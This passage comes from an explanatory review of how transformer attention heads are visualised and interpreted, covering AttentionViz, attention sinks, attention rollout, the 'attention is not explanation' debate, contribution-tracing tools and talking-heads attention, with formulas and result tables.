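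For ViT-32, the team made artificial images. On colour and brightness gradients, one head arranged grey patches by brightness and another arranged coloured patches by hue, regardless of their position in the image. A third head sorted wave patterns by frequency and angle. Artificial images make such patterns easy to see but limit the conclusions. Patches of a plain gradient differ in little besides colour, so a head that matches patches on general similarity would also sort them by colour. One interviewee, a vision scientist, was more curious about heads that don't attend to similar patches, and proposed showing the model the same stripes on a zebra and on an umbrella.

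In head 8 of layer 0 in ViT-32, the projection placed each query almost exactly on the key of the same patch, and the attention weights showed every patch attending to itself. The team then compared the head's query and key matrices directly, without relying on the projection, and found that they were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94.

In many of GPT-2's early-layer heads, short queries go with long keys or the reverse, and none of the interviewees could explain why. Averaged over all heads, queries were 4.59 units shorter than keys, while in BERT they were 0.41 units longer. This gap prompted the team to add the scaling step. The gap doesn't affect where a head attends, since multiplying the queries by $c$ and dividing the keys by $c$ would remove it without changing any attention pattern. It may matter for training, though. The team points to later work on a very large vision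 transformer that traced serious training instability to uncontrolled growth in query and key lengths.

### Attention to the first token

In many GPT-2 heads, most of the attention goes to the first token, especially in the later layers. Vig and Belinkov treated this token as a null position for heads that find no match, but in 2023 Yeh and colleagues still listed the phenomenon as an open question. It is now called the attention sink, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of it.

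Large modern models have sinks too. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B. They argue that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Every attention layer blends information from different positions, and after enough layers the vectors become hard to tell apart. A head that attends mostly to a token with a small value vector slows this blending.

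Researchers tested Google's Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and following the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the special token that normally opens a text. This fits the argument, but text without that token is also an unusual input, which alone could have disturbed the model.

The same paper illustrates the null position with a head that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the opening token the smallest, so the head has an effect after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

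In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that tasks of this kind require a sink. The model in the paper must output the average of the preceding tokens when it meets a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Softmax weights sum to 1, so the head can't attend to nothing. To output zero, it has to put its weight on tokens whose values are close to zero. If ordinary tokens had such values, the head would lose the content it needs to average at the trigger. The first token has no content to lose, so it can serve as the sink.

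Ran-Milo proves that in a one-layer model the weight on the opening token approaches 1 at every non-trigger position as the error goes to zero. For deeper models the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. The proof attributes the sink to softmax, which forces the weights in a row to sum to 1. If a ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zeros, replaces the softmax, that constraint disappears and a model can solve the task with no weight on the opening token.

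*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how GPT-2 small, one of the models in AttentionViz, builds its sink. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector $b$, the query bias, to every query in a head. This is the shift that does not cancel. It adds $b\cdot k_t$ to every logit in column $t$, so keys that line up with $b$ get higher logits from every query. The first position gets by far the largest boost. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the vector that encodes "position 1" into one with three very large entries, and the key matrices of later heads map these entries to keys that line up with the query bias.

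The evidence comes from interventions on 300 texts of 40 tokens each. Without intervention, tokens in the second half of a text put 56% of their attention on the first token, averaged over the heads of layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model or input | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Erase the first token's own word vector | 56.1% |
| Remove the query bias in every layer | 25.1% |
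| Zero the key weights for the three large entries | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 56.3% |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 1.7% |

GPT-2 therefore attends to the first position whatever word is there. But removing the bias leaves almost half the effect, so other parts of the model must contribute. Ran-Milo and colleagues also point out that many models have sinks without having a query bias, so different designs produce sinks through different mechanisms.

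The proof does not settle whether language models need sinks in practice. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, report that changes to architecture and training can suppress sinks without making a model worse at predicting text. They think sinks help to bias certain heads towards nearby words. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns one exact task and weights that must sum to a fixed amount. Researchers also disagree about what the sink is for. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one interpretation of it as a null position and another as a staging area, where the model stores information to retrieve later.

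A popular remedy is a gate, which lets a head scale down its own output. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating cuts the attention on the sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but leaves the sink's location largely unchanged. A heatmap of a gated model may therefore still have a bright column, though fainter than before.

A strong line to the first token is weak evidence about the content of the text. AttentionViz lets the user hide that token and rescales the remaining weights to compensate. This reveals patterns that the first token's large weight had obscured, but it also exaggerates them. If the first token had 95% of the attention, each remaining line is drawn twenty times as strong as its real weight.

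### What seven experts said

Before building the tool, Yeh and colleagues interviewed four doctoral students and a professor who worked on machine learning. All five wanted to understand what different heads do. Three hoped that comparing heads would help with pruning, since a developer might be able to delete one of two heads that behave alike. Four wanted to spot anomalies, such as a model that gives the right answer while attending to the wrong thing.

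Two of the five came back to try the finished tool, along with an interpretability researcher and a doctoral student in vision science, so only four of the study's seven experts saw AttentionViz. Each got a demonstration and heard some of the team's findings before giving an opinion, which makes their interest in the spirals weaker evidence. Two of them did notice the attention to the first token by themselves.

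Several users thought the matrix view was the most original and useful part, since 144 coordinated plots are harder to program than small plots. One worried that so many heads and features might overwhelm people and asked for a summary.

The sharpest objection came from an expert who liked the spirals but knew that t-SNE and UMAP projections distort the data, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The tool's sentence and image views partly address this by letting a user check the attention weights for one input at a time, but they can't confirm that a shape made of 10,000 points reflects the 64-dimensional original.

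The same expert wanted to see "how two attention patterns connect in different heads". Another asked for a numerical measure of how similar two heads are. AttentionViz offers neither because of how it makes its plots.

### Why positions can't be compared between heads

Each head gets its own plot, with its own shift $v$, its own factor $c$ and its own projection. A point in the top left corner of one plot has no relation to a point in the top left corner of the next. Using one shift and one factor for all heads would not fix this, because the freedom in a head's vectors goes much further than $c$. Take any invertible matrix $M$ with $d_k$ rows and columns, multiply the query matrix by it and the key matrix by the transpose of its inverse. Then

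$$XW_i^QM\,\big(XW_i^KM^{-\top}\big)^\top=XW_i^QMM^{-1}W_i^{K\top}X^\top=Q_iK_i^\top,$$

and the head's logits are the same as before, although all its queries and keys have moved. The scaling by $c$ is the special case in which $M$ is $c$ times the identity. A coordinate that means "plural noun" in one head could mean anything in another, and training gives the model no reason to line them up.

A reader can compare the shapes of different heads' plots. Two spirals probably both indicate positional heads, and a search can show that a word clusters in one head and scatters in another. But similar plots don't show whether two heads are connected, which is what a reader wants to see in a layer with head mixing. Logit mixing also makes closeness between a query and a key a less reliable sign of attention, because the attention then depends on other heads' logits too.

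The team names two further limits. The plots leave out the value vectors, so they can show that one token attends to another but not what it receives. AttentionViz is also built for exploration, so users can't change a model to test whether a pattern matters for its output. In practice, users also can't enter their own sentences, because the server loads coordinates computed in advance.

### Successors

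Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, two of the authors of AttentionViz, returned to the shared space of queries and keys in 2026, this time with a way to test what they saw. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, first choose a feature, such as "belongs to the category the prompt asks about". They average the product $qk^\top$ over pairs in which the key has the feature, do the same for pairs in which it doesn't, and subtract:

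$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[qk^\top\mid\text{match}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[qk^\top\mid\text{no match}\big].$$

The difference $\Delta C$ excludes whatever the two groups have in common. Its singular value decomposition gives the few directions in query space and in key space along which the head compares the feature, and the researchers plot only those directions.

They applied this to heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, needed a single direction. In the PCA plot, queries and keys of the same category line up.

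To check that the head uses these directions, the researchers swapped the corresponding components of two keys, such as those of a fruit and an animal. Much of the attention moved with them, and far less moved when the researchers swapped components along random directions. Some attention didn't move, so the head must also respond to features the method hadn't found.

This largely addresses the concern of the expert who didn't know whether to trust the plot. Lee and colleagues still use UMAP with care. In one case they print a UMAP plot next to a PCA plot of the same vectors, because UMAP makes the clusters easier to see but doesn't preserve distance, so it can't show whether queries and keys line up. Unlike AttentionViz, their method requires knowing which feature to look for, so it would never reveal an unexpected spiral.

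The other request, for a view of how heads connect, needs a space that heads share. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use the residual stream, which every head reads from and writes to. In GPT-2 small it has 768 dimensions, and each weight matrix of a head spans a 64-dimensional subspace of it. The overlap of two subspaces is

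$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between them. The result runs from 0, when they have no direction in common, to 64, when they coincide. Multiplying a query matrix by an invertible $M$ doesn't change the subspace it spans, so the arbitrary coordinates that spoil comparisons in AttentionViz make no difference here.

Yamagiwa and colleagues draw the strongest overlaps as lines between heads in a wiring diagram. Some of these lines link previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, the pairing that Elhage and colleagues had described. The diagram needs no input text because the measure uses only weights. But the measure compares what one head writes with what a head in a later layer reads, so the diagram has no lines between heads in the same layer.

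## Tools that combine heads into one picture

A model with hundreds of heads produces hundreds of attention patterns, but a reader often only wants to know which input words mattered for one answer. BertViz can superimpose a few heads, but their lines soon cover one another. Two other approaches give a single picture of the whole model. One averages the attention patterns in each layer, and the other splits each layer's output into contributions from individual heads and keeps only the large ones.

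### Attention rollout

In the first layer, the vector at each position represents the token at that position. In higher layers, every vector already contains information from many other tokens, so a large weight on position 4 in layer 10 needn't mean that the model is drawing on token 4. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. Let $A_i^{(\ell)}$ be the pattern of head $i$ in layer $\ell$. Rollout first averages over the $H$ heads:

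$$\bar A^{(\ell)}=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}A_i^{(\ell)}.$$

It then accounts for the residual stream. A layer adds its result to the vectors it receives, so if attention did nothing but average those vectors, $X$ would become $X+\bar A^{(\ell)}X=(I+\bar A^{(\ell)})X$. Halving the matrix makes its rows sum to 1 again. The last step multiplies the layers together, with the last layer on the left:

$$R=\tilde A^{(L)}\cdots\tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\big(I+\bar A^{(\ell)}\big).$$

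The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ of $R$ is the share of position $s$'s final vector that rollout traces to input token $t$. The final visualisation is a heatmap of $R$ or of one of its rows.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer with 6 layers of 8 heads, which they trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. To measure how much each word mattered, they replaced it with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They correlated these scores with the attention from the position used for classification to each word. For raw attention, the rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. For rollout, it rose from 0.32 in the first layer to 0.71 in the last.

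That is a clear gain in the upper layers, but the model was small and the task was easy. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, rollout's correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance never exceeded 0.13, compared with about 0.09 for raw attention.

Rollout also tends to blur with depth. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between two rows of $R$:

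$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\max_{s,u}\sum_t|R_{st}-R_{ut}|.$$

When $\kappa$ is near 0, all rows are nearly the same, so the picture barely changes with the position the reader selects. In transformers trained to predict a person's age from blood measurements, rollout's rows grew more alike with depth. Biccari and colleagues warn that this alone isn't evidence of learning, because multiplying many such matrices can have the same effect. They treat rollout only as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, because it leaves out the value and output matrices, the rescaling and the feed-forward networks.

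### What the average hides

Averaging the attention matrices loses information because the heads in a layer move different content. A layer computes $Y=\sum_i A_iXW_i^VW_i^O$, and the product $W_i^VW_i^O$ differs between heads, so two layers with the same average attention can produce quite different outputs. Averaging would lose nothing if every product were the same matrix $M$, because the sum would then simplify to $Y=H\bar AXM$, where $H$ is the number of heads and $\bar A$ is the average attention matrix.

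Take a text of two tokens and a layer with two heads and no mask. In head 1 each token attends to itself, and in head 2 each attends to the other:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average makes it look as if neither head has any preference, because two heads that spread their attention evenly would give the same $\bar A$. Suppose head 1 passes on a vector $xM$ and head 2 passes on its negative, $-xM$. The layer with opposite patterns outputs $(x_1-x_2)M$ at the first token and $(x_2-x_1)M$ at the second, so it computes how the two tokens differ. The layer with even patterns outputs zero at both. Rollout gives the same picture for both layers, with 0.75 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. Six such layers in a row would give entries of 0.508 and 0.492, which look uniform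 on a heatmap.

The loss grows when rollout multiplies layers, because

$$\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}=\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_i\sum_j A_i^{(2)}A_j^{(1)}.$$

Every pair of heads counts equally, whether or not the later head uses the earlier one's output. With 12 heads per layer, the route through one previous-token head and one induction head is one of 144 terms.

Averaging also makes attention look more diffuse. A common measure of spread is entropy, $-\sum_t p_t\log_2p_t$, which is 0 when all the weight is on one token. In the example, it is 0 for both heads and 1 bit for their average. *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-aware Core-set Selection* (2026) includes a proof that when heads attend to separate sets of tokens, the entropy of their average always exceeds the average of their entropies. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports the same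 gap in practice. Its image model, trained with extra losses that encourage heads to specialise, had lower entropy per head than the original DINOv2 model, but high entropy once the heads were averaged.

Averages of summary scores can also hide what individual heads do. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, followed all 448 heads that link the frames of a video in a 760-million-parameter video generator. They scored each head from 0 (attention spread evenly over the 16 frames) to nearly 1 (attention on very few frames). During training the mean score fell from 0.252 to 0.110. Sixteen heads went the other way, from 0.258 to 0.488, and one of them went from an even spread to placing 76% of its attention on each frame's own position. Ha and colleagues picked these heads partly because their scores had risen, so the rise is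 expected, but it wasn't visible in the mean. Their tests didn't establish that the sixteen heads affect video quality.

*Action QFormer* (Ji, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares attention heads in a robot navigation model given the instruction to move towards a staircase. After training on actions, some heads in the baseline had shifted to irrelevant parts of the image, while others still concentrated on the staircase. Ji, Tang and colleagues selected this single example as an illustration.

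*ProxyAttn*, a 2025 paper, found that in a Llama model given texts of 8,000 tokens, heads outside the first layer largely focused on the same tokens and differed mainly in how sharply they concentrated on them. For such a model, an average across heads may rank the tokens about right but misrepresent how sharply any given head concentrates.

Abnar and Zuidema averaged "for simplicity", and their appendix has a version that keeps one head separate: multiply that head's pattern by the averaged rollout of the layers below. They caution that analysing heads separately ignores the mixing of information between heads, by which they mean the feed-forward network that follows attention. Head mixing inside the attention layer is a different matter, and their formula handles it badly. If a layer mixes weights with coefficients $m_{ij}$, the average of its mixed patterns is

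$$\frac1H\sum_i\sum_j m_{ij}A_j=\frac1H\sum_j c_jA_j,\qquad c_j=\sum_i m_{ij}.$$

The average over heads depends on the mixing matrix only through its column sums $c_j$. A layer that leaves every pattern in place and a layer that moves each pattern to a different head both have column sums of 1, so their averages are identical for the same source patterns. If the column sums don't average 1, the rows of the averaged matrix don't sum to 1, and rollout's entries are no longer shares. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models with standard attention.

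### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Rollout assumes that attention weights measure how much information moves. Researchers were already arguing about a related assumption, that the words with the largest weights are responsible for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested it on recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, then combine the results using a single set of attention weights rather than multiple heads.

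"Attention is not Explanation" compares attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, and the change in the prediction when the word is left out. On IMDb film reviews, the weights' rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 is full agreement) was about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with the leave-one-out change. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, both correlations were below 0.15.

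Jain and Wallace then kept the trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights. For one negative review, the original weights were highest for the word "waste". An alternative set was highest for "was", yet the output stayed at 0.01, a confident negative. Shuffling the review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Since "waste" and "was" can't both be the reason for the output, they concluded that a heatmap of weights shouldn't be treated as an explanation.

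Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters trained alongside the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had changed the weights independently of those parameters. They had also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which the network reduces to one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a set of weights can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

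"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether its tasks needed attention at all. When all attention weights were made equal, the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts. A test on the second task can't reveal much about attention, because the network hardly uses it.

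In their most informative experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred a network's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. If the weights suited only the network that produced them, they should not help the simpler model. For comparison, they also trained an adversary, a complete network that makes nearly the same predictions as the original with different attention weights, and transferred its weights too.

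| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights and the simple model's own weights on all four tasks, so they carry information about which words matter. The adversary's weights did much worse than the original ones on three tasks, so they were not equally good explanations. They did just as well on the anaemia task, so Jain and Wallace's objection holds for that task.

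The two papers' results differ less than their titles suggest. Learned attention weights contain information about importance, but they don't identify the reason for a particular prediction. Jain and Wallace also tested an encoder that handles each word separately, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple model does. On IMDb, its weights correlated with gradients at about 0.65. That suggests much of the problem comes from the recurrent network blending the words before attention is applied. The upper layers of a transformer have the same problem.

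How much a token contributes to a head's output depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a token whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes 0.09 to the output and the second contributes 0.5, but the heatmap makes the first look more important because it shows only the weights.

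There is an exact version of Jain and Wallace's finding here as well. Let $N$ be a matrix with $NV_i=0$. Then

$$(A_i+N)V_i=A_iV_i,$$

so adding $N$ to the pattern leaves the head's result untouched. With value vectors of 64 numbers and no mask, any text of 66 tokens or more allows a nonzero $N$ whose rows sum to 0, and a small enough multiple of it keeps all the weights positive. The head then has infinitely many valid attention patterns with the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) separates a pattern into an effective part and a part that has no influence on the result. In one BERT head, most of the raw attention went to the markers at the start and end of sentences or stayed near the diagonal. In the effective part, the attention on the markers had vanished.

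The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes these disputes as the reason researchers moved from looking at attention to changing heads and observing the effect.

### Tracing a prediction with the LM Transparency Tool

An intermediate option keeps the attention patterns but weights the heads by their effect. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) scores each head by its relevance to a chosen output class and by gradients, discards negative contributions, and combines the layers much as rollout does. Unlike plain rollout, this method produces different maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photo.

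Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, go further and split up the layer's output itself. Their tool, built mostly at Meta, draws the part of a model's computation that mattered for one predicted token. It builds on the sum over heads that Elhage and colleagues derived, and splits it further by source token. With $x_t$ for the input vector of token $t$, the output at position $s$ is

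$$y_s=\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{t}(A_i)_{st}\;x_tW_i^VW_i^O.$$

An attention layer updates a token's residual stream vector by adding a sum of vectors, one for each head and source token. With 12 heads and 20 tokens, there are up to 240 of these vectors, and adding them to the existing residual stream vector gives exactly the new one. The update can be split this way because the heads have separate value and output matrices and don't mix before the addition.

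The tool runs the model once and stores these terms along with the feed-forward outputs. Starting from the prediction in the top layer, it uses a method published by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita in 2024 to score how important each term was to the vector it helped form. It keeps the edges that score above a threshold, moves down to the vectors those edges came from, and repeats this until it reaches the input. The result is a graph, sparser at higher thresholds, in which circles represent vectors, green lines represent attention between positions, and purple squares represent feed-forward networks.

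Clicking a green line shows which head contributed most to it and how much the others contributed. For the selected head, the tool displays the ordinary attention pattern and a contribution map, which shows how much each token influenced the layer's output through that head. Each row of the attention pattern must sum to 1 even when the head has little effect, while a row of the contribution map sums to the head's importance and can be almost blank. A token with a large attention weight but a small value vector therefore shows only a small contribution. The tool can also show which words a head's output makes more or less likely.

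According to Tufanov and colleagues, this is about 100 times faster than methods that change one component at a time and rerun the model. But the scores measure only how much each vector contributed to a sum. They don't show what would happen without that vector, because another head might compensate. The scores also take the attention weights as given, so the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did.

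In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) use the same additivity in a tool called HeadLens. It sets the results of all heads but one to zero, applies the output projection, and decodes what remains into words. They used it to study how vision-language models count objects, after an intervention test identified 43 of 784 heads as important.

Tufanov and colleagues list GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 as supported models, none of which uses head mixing. With logit mixing, the sum over heads still holds if the mixed patterns $A'_i$ replace $A_i$. The tool would draw a correct graph for the resulting heads, but the graph would not show that other heads had influenced their patterns. With weight mixing, the output can be grouped by source head or by resulting head, so "the contribution of head 3" has two exact values. A user would have to choose one when writing the code that connects the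 model to the tool.

### When one function uses several heads

The tools described so far treat the head as the natural unit, but replacement experiments by Jermyn and colleagues gave moderate evidence against this. They suspect attention superposition, in which a layer performs more functions than it has heads, so each function is spread over several heads and each head takes part in several functions. A contribution graph would split such a function into pieces, some of which could be too small to pass the threshold.

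Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found something similar in models that name the main object in a photo. They blocked the flow of image information through one head at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for 80% of the photos, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect. So they blocked many random sets of heads and fitted a linear model,

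$$\hat\pi(x)=\sum_h\theta_hx_h+b,$$

where $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked, $\hat\pi$ is the predicted score of the right answer, and $\theta_h$ is the contribution of head $h$. On average the fit explained more than 77% of the variance in each of ten models. A head's contribution didn't necessarily follow the amount of attention it paid to the image, which is further evidence against reading importance from weights.

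This is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. Kim and colleagues needed far more heads to destroy the answer than to restore most of it, which suggests redundancy, where several heads can each perform the function and some compensate for the loss of others. In strict superposition, the heads can perform the function only in combination.

If heads are the wrong unit, one remedy is to learn better units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at any time. Each small head's output at a position is one number times a fixed vector. The method, called Lorsa, recovers cleaner versions of known types such as induction heads and heads that attend to the first token. A reader can still view each small head's attention pattern in the usual way, but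 these patterns belong to the replacement, so they describe the original layer only as well as the replacement imitates it.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) keeps the original heads and links them to features, which are directions in a model's vectors that represent a recognisable property. For each feature, it ranks the heads that drive it most and displays their attention over the image. The top-ranked heads tend to attend to the relevant region, while the lowest-ranked ones, shown as a control, generally don't. This shows which heads drive a feature, but the attention patterns displayed are still those of whole heads.

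Kamath and colleagues instead break up the attention logit. Suppose the vector of the querying token is a sum of features, $x_s=\sum_fa_fu_f$, and the vector of the token it may attend to is $x_t=\sum_gb_gu_g$. Leaving aside what the features fail to capture, the logit of head $i$ becomes

$$(L_i)_{st}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_f\sum_g a_fb_g\;u_fW_i^QW_i^{K\top}u_g^\top.$$

Each term measures how much one pair of features, such as "asks for the correct option" and "is the correct option", raised or lowered the logit. The largest terms give a reason for the attention, which neither a heatmap nor a contribution graph provides.

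The papers on Lorsa and on feature ranking study standard attention, and Kamath and colleagues report no test on a layer with head mixing. Lorsa could in principle imitate such a layer, since it needs only the layer's inputs and outputs, but its small heads would reproduce the mixing without a separate mixing matrix to inspect. The logit formula is easier to adapt. With logit mixing, $W_i^QW_i^{K\top}$ becomes $\sum_jm_{ij}W_j^QW_j^{K\top}$, so each term corresponds to a pair of features and a source head $j$. Displaying these terms could show which source heads and features made a resulting head attend to a token.

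## Talking-heads attention: plotting the mixing matrices

Drawing heads separately makes sense as long as the model computes them separately. In March 2020, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced talking-heads attention, which mixes the heads' computations, and plotted the mixing coefficients. The plots show only relations between heads, not tokens or attention patterns.

The design was meant to solve a problem with using many heads. A layer of fixed size can have a few heads with long queries and keys or many heads with short ones. More heads let the layer detect more kinds of relation at once, but beyond some number the model gets worse. Shazeer and colleagues believed that the dot product of two very short vectors carries too little information to separate good matches from bad ones. In their design, every attention pattern can use the queries and keys of all the heads.

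### One matrix before the softmax, one after

The layer starts like a standard one. Each query-key head $j$ computes its logits $L_j$ from its own queries and keys. A learned matrix $P_l$ then mixes the logits, a softmax turns each mixed grid into an attention pattern, and a second learned matrix $P_w$ mixes the patterns:

$$A_i=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{h_k}(P_l)_{ji}\,L_j\Big),\qquad A'_v=\sum_{i=1}^{h}(P_w)_{iv}\,A_i.$$

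Finally, each mixed grid $A'_v$ multiplies the values of value head $v$, and the output projection adds up the results as usual. In both matrices, each row belongs to a source head and each column to a resulting head. The coefficients are the same for every text and every pair of tokens, although an appendix to the paper also reports experiments with a version that computes them from the input.

The sums run over different ranges because the layer has separate head counts for queries and keys ($h_k$), the softmax ($h$) and values ($h_v$), and these can differ. One tested model had 6 query-key heads, 24 softmax heads and 6 value heads. A tool that draws "every head" of such a layer could draw 6 grids of logits, 24 attention patterns or 6 grids of mixed weights. AttentionViz, which plots queries and keys, would have 6 scatterplots for 24 patterns. Those patterns are less varied than a reader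 might expect from their number, since they all come from combinations of the same 6 logit grids.

Raising only the softmax count from 6 to 24 improved the model, and Shazeer and colleagues considered this count particularly important. The public code in TensorFlow's *talking_heads_attention.py*, a file from Google's collection of model code, is less flexible because both mixing matrices are square and all three counts are equal.

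### What the mixing gained

The main tests used T5, an encoder-decoder model with 12 layers in each half, trained to fill in missing stretches of text. The researchers kept the number of parameters in the queries, keys and values constant, so more heads meant shorter vectors. The table gives log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) and the time per training step.

| Heads | Numbers per query | Standard | Talking heads | Step time, standard | Step time, talking heads |
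|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 1.695 | 1.659 | 0.14 s | 0.16 s |
| 12 | 64 | 1.678 | 1.641 | 0.15 s | 0.18 s |
| 24 | 32 | 1.669 | 1.624 | 0.17 s | 0.22 s |
| 48 | 16 | 1.682 | 1.603 | 0.21 s | 0.32 s |

Standard attention gets worse when the number of heads rises from 24 to 48, while talking-heads attention keeps improving. Compared with standard attention, talking-heads attention lowers perplexity by about 4% at 24 heads and 8% at 48. Each figure comes from a single full training run, but the researchers also repeated the first eighth of training four times for each setting. The repeats varied by less than 0.01, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

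Mixing adds only 1,152 parameters ($2\times24^2$) to the about 2.4 million in a layer with 24 heads. A standard model with 24 heads and twice as many attention parameters reached 1.625, practically the same as talking-heads attention. Both took 0.22 seconds per step, so mixing saved parameters but no time.

A model can also use either matrix alone. With 24 heads, logit mixing alone gave 1.652 and weight mixing alone 1.636, against 1.669 with neither and 1.624 with both. This only partly fits the original motive. Weight mixing helped more, even though it leaves every head with its own short vectors, while logit mixing is the step that makes up for short queries and keys. After further training on language tasks, each kind of mixing alone scored slightly below standard attention on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another (85.86% and 86.12% against 86.41%), but the two together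 scored 87.42%.

The gain also depended on the type of attention layer. With mixing only in the decoder's attention to its own text, log-perplexity was 1.671, no better than without mixing. Mixing only in the decoder's attention to the encoder gave 1.646. Mixing only in the encoder gave 1.655 and most of the benefit on language tasks. The first result is weak evidence that mixing wouldn't help today's large language models, which usually have only a decoder, because T5's decoder can get much of the information it uses from the encoder.

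### Where the design went, and what held it back

The best-known use of talking-heads attention is in image models. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, built it into CaiT, a family of image classifiers with up to 48 layers of attention between patches. Adding talking heads was one step in developing CaiT from an earlier model, and it raised accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark from 80.0% to 80.5%. The best model reached 86.5%, but most of the later improvement came from other changes, such as greater depth, higher resolution and learning from a second network.

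Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *WeChat Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT21*, used talking-heads attention because they were combining many translation models and wanted them to make different mistakes. The models that used it were slightly worse, but their translations differed more from the other models' than those of any other variant they tried.

Mixing the heads adds computation. For each pair of tokens, a standard layer multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. With $H$ heads of $d$ numbers each, mixing increases the number of multiplications in this part by a factor of $1+H/d$, which means 75% more for 24 heads of 32 numbers and 300% more for 48 heads of 16. Shazeer and colleagues warned from the start that the extra work consists of products with very small matrices, which AI chips handle poorly. In 2024, *Depth-Wise Convolutions in Vision Transformers for Efficient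 Training on Small Datasets* called talking-heads attention "extremely time-consuming" and removed it from CaiT.

FlashAttention added another obstacle in 2022. It runs two to three times as fast as standard PyTorch code, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). *Knocking-Heads Attention* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls talking-heads attention incompatible with FlashAttention because mixing needs the full attention grids. Zhenzhong Lan, a co-author of that paper, had the initial idea for talking-heads attention.

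Talking-heads attention is incompatible with existing kernels because they treat each head separately, but a different kernel could support it. The kernel could mix logits block by block, since each mixed logit depends only on the heads' logits for the same two tokens, though it would have to hold the block for every head at once. Mixing weights is harder because the kernel has to divide each head's weights by that head's row total before adding them to another head's, and the total is available only after the last block. The kernel could go through the keys twice, once for the totals and once for the mixed weights, but it would then have to compute all the logits twice.

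### What the heatmaps show

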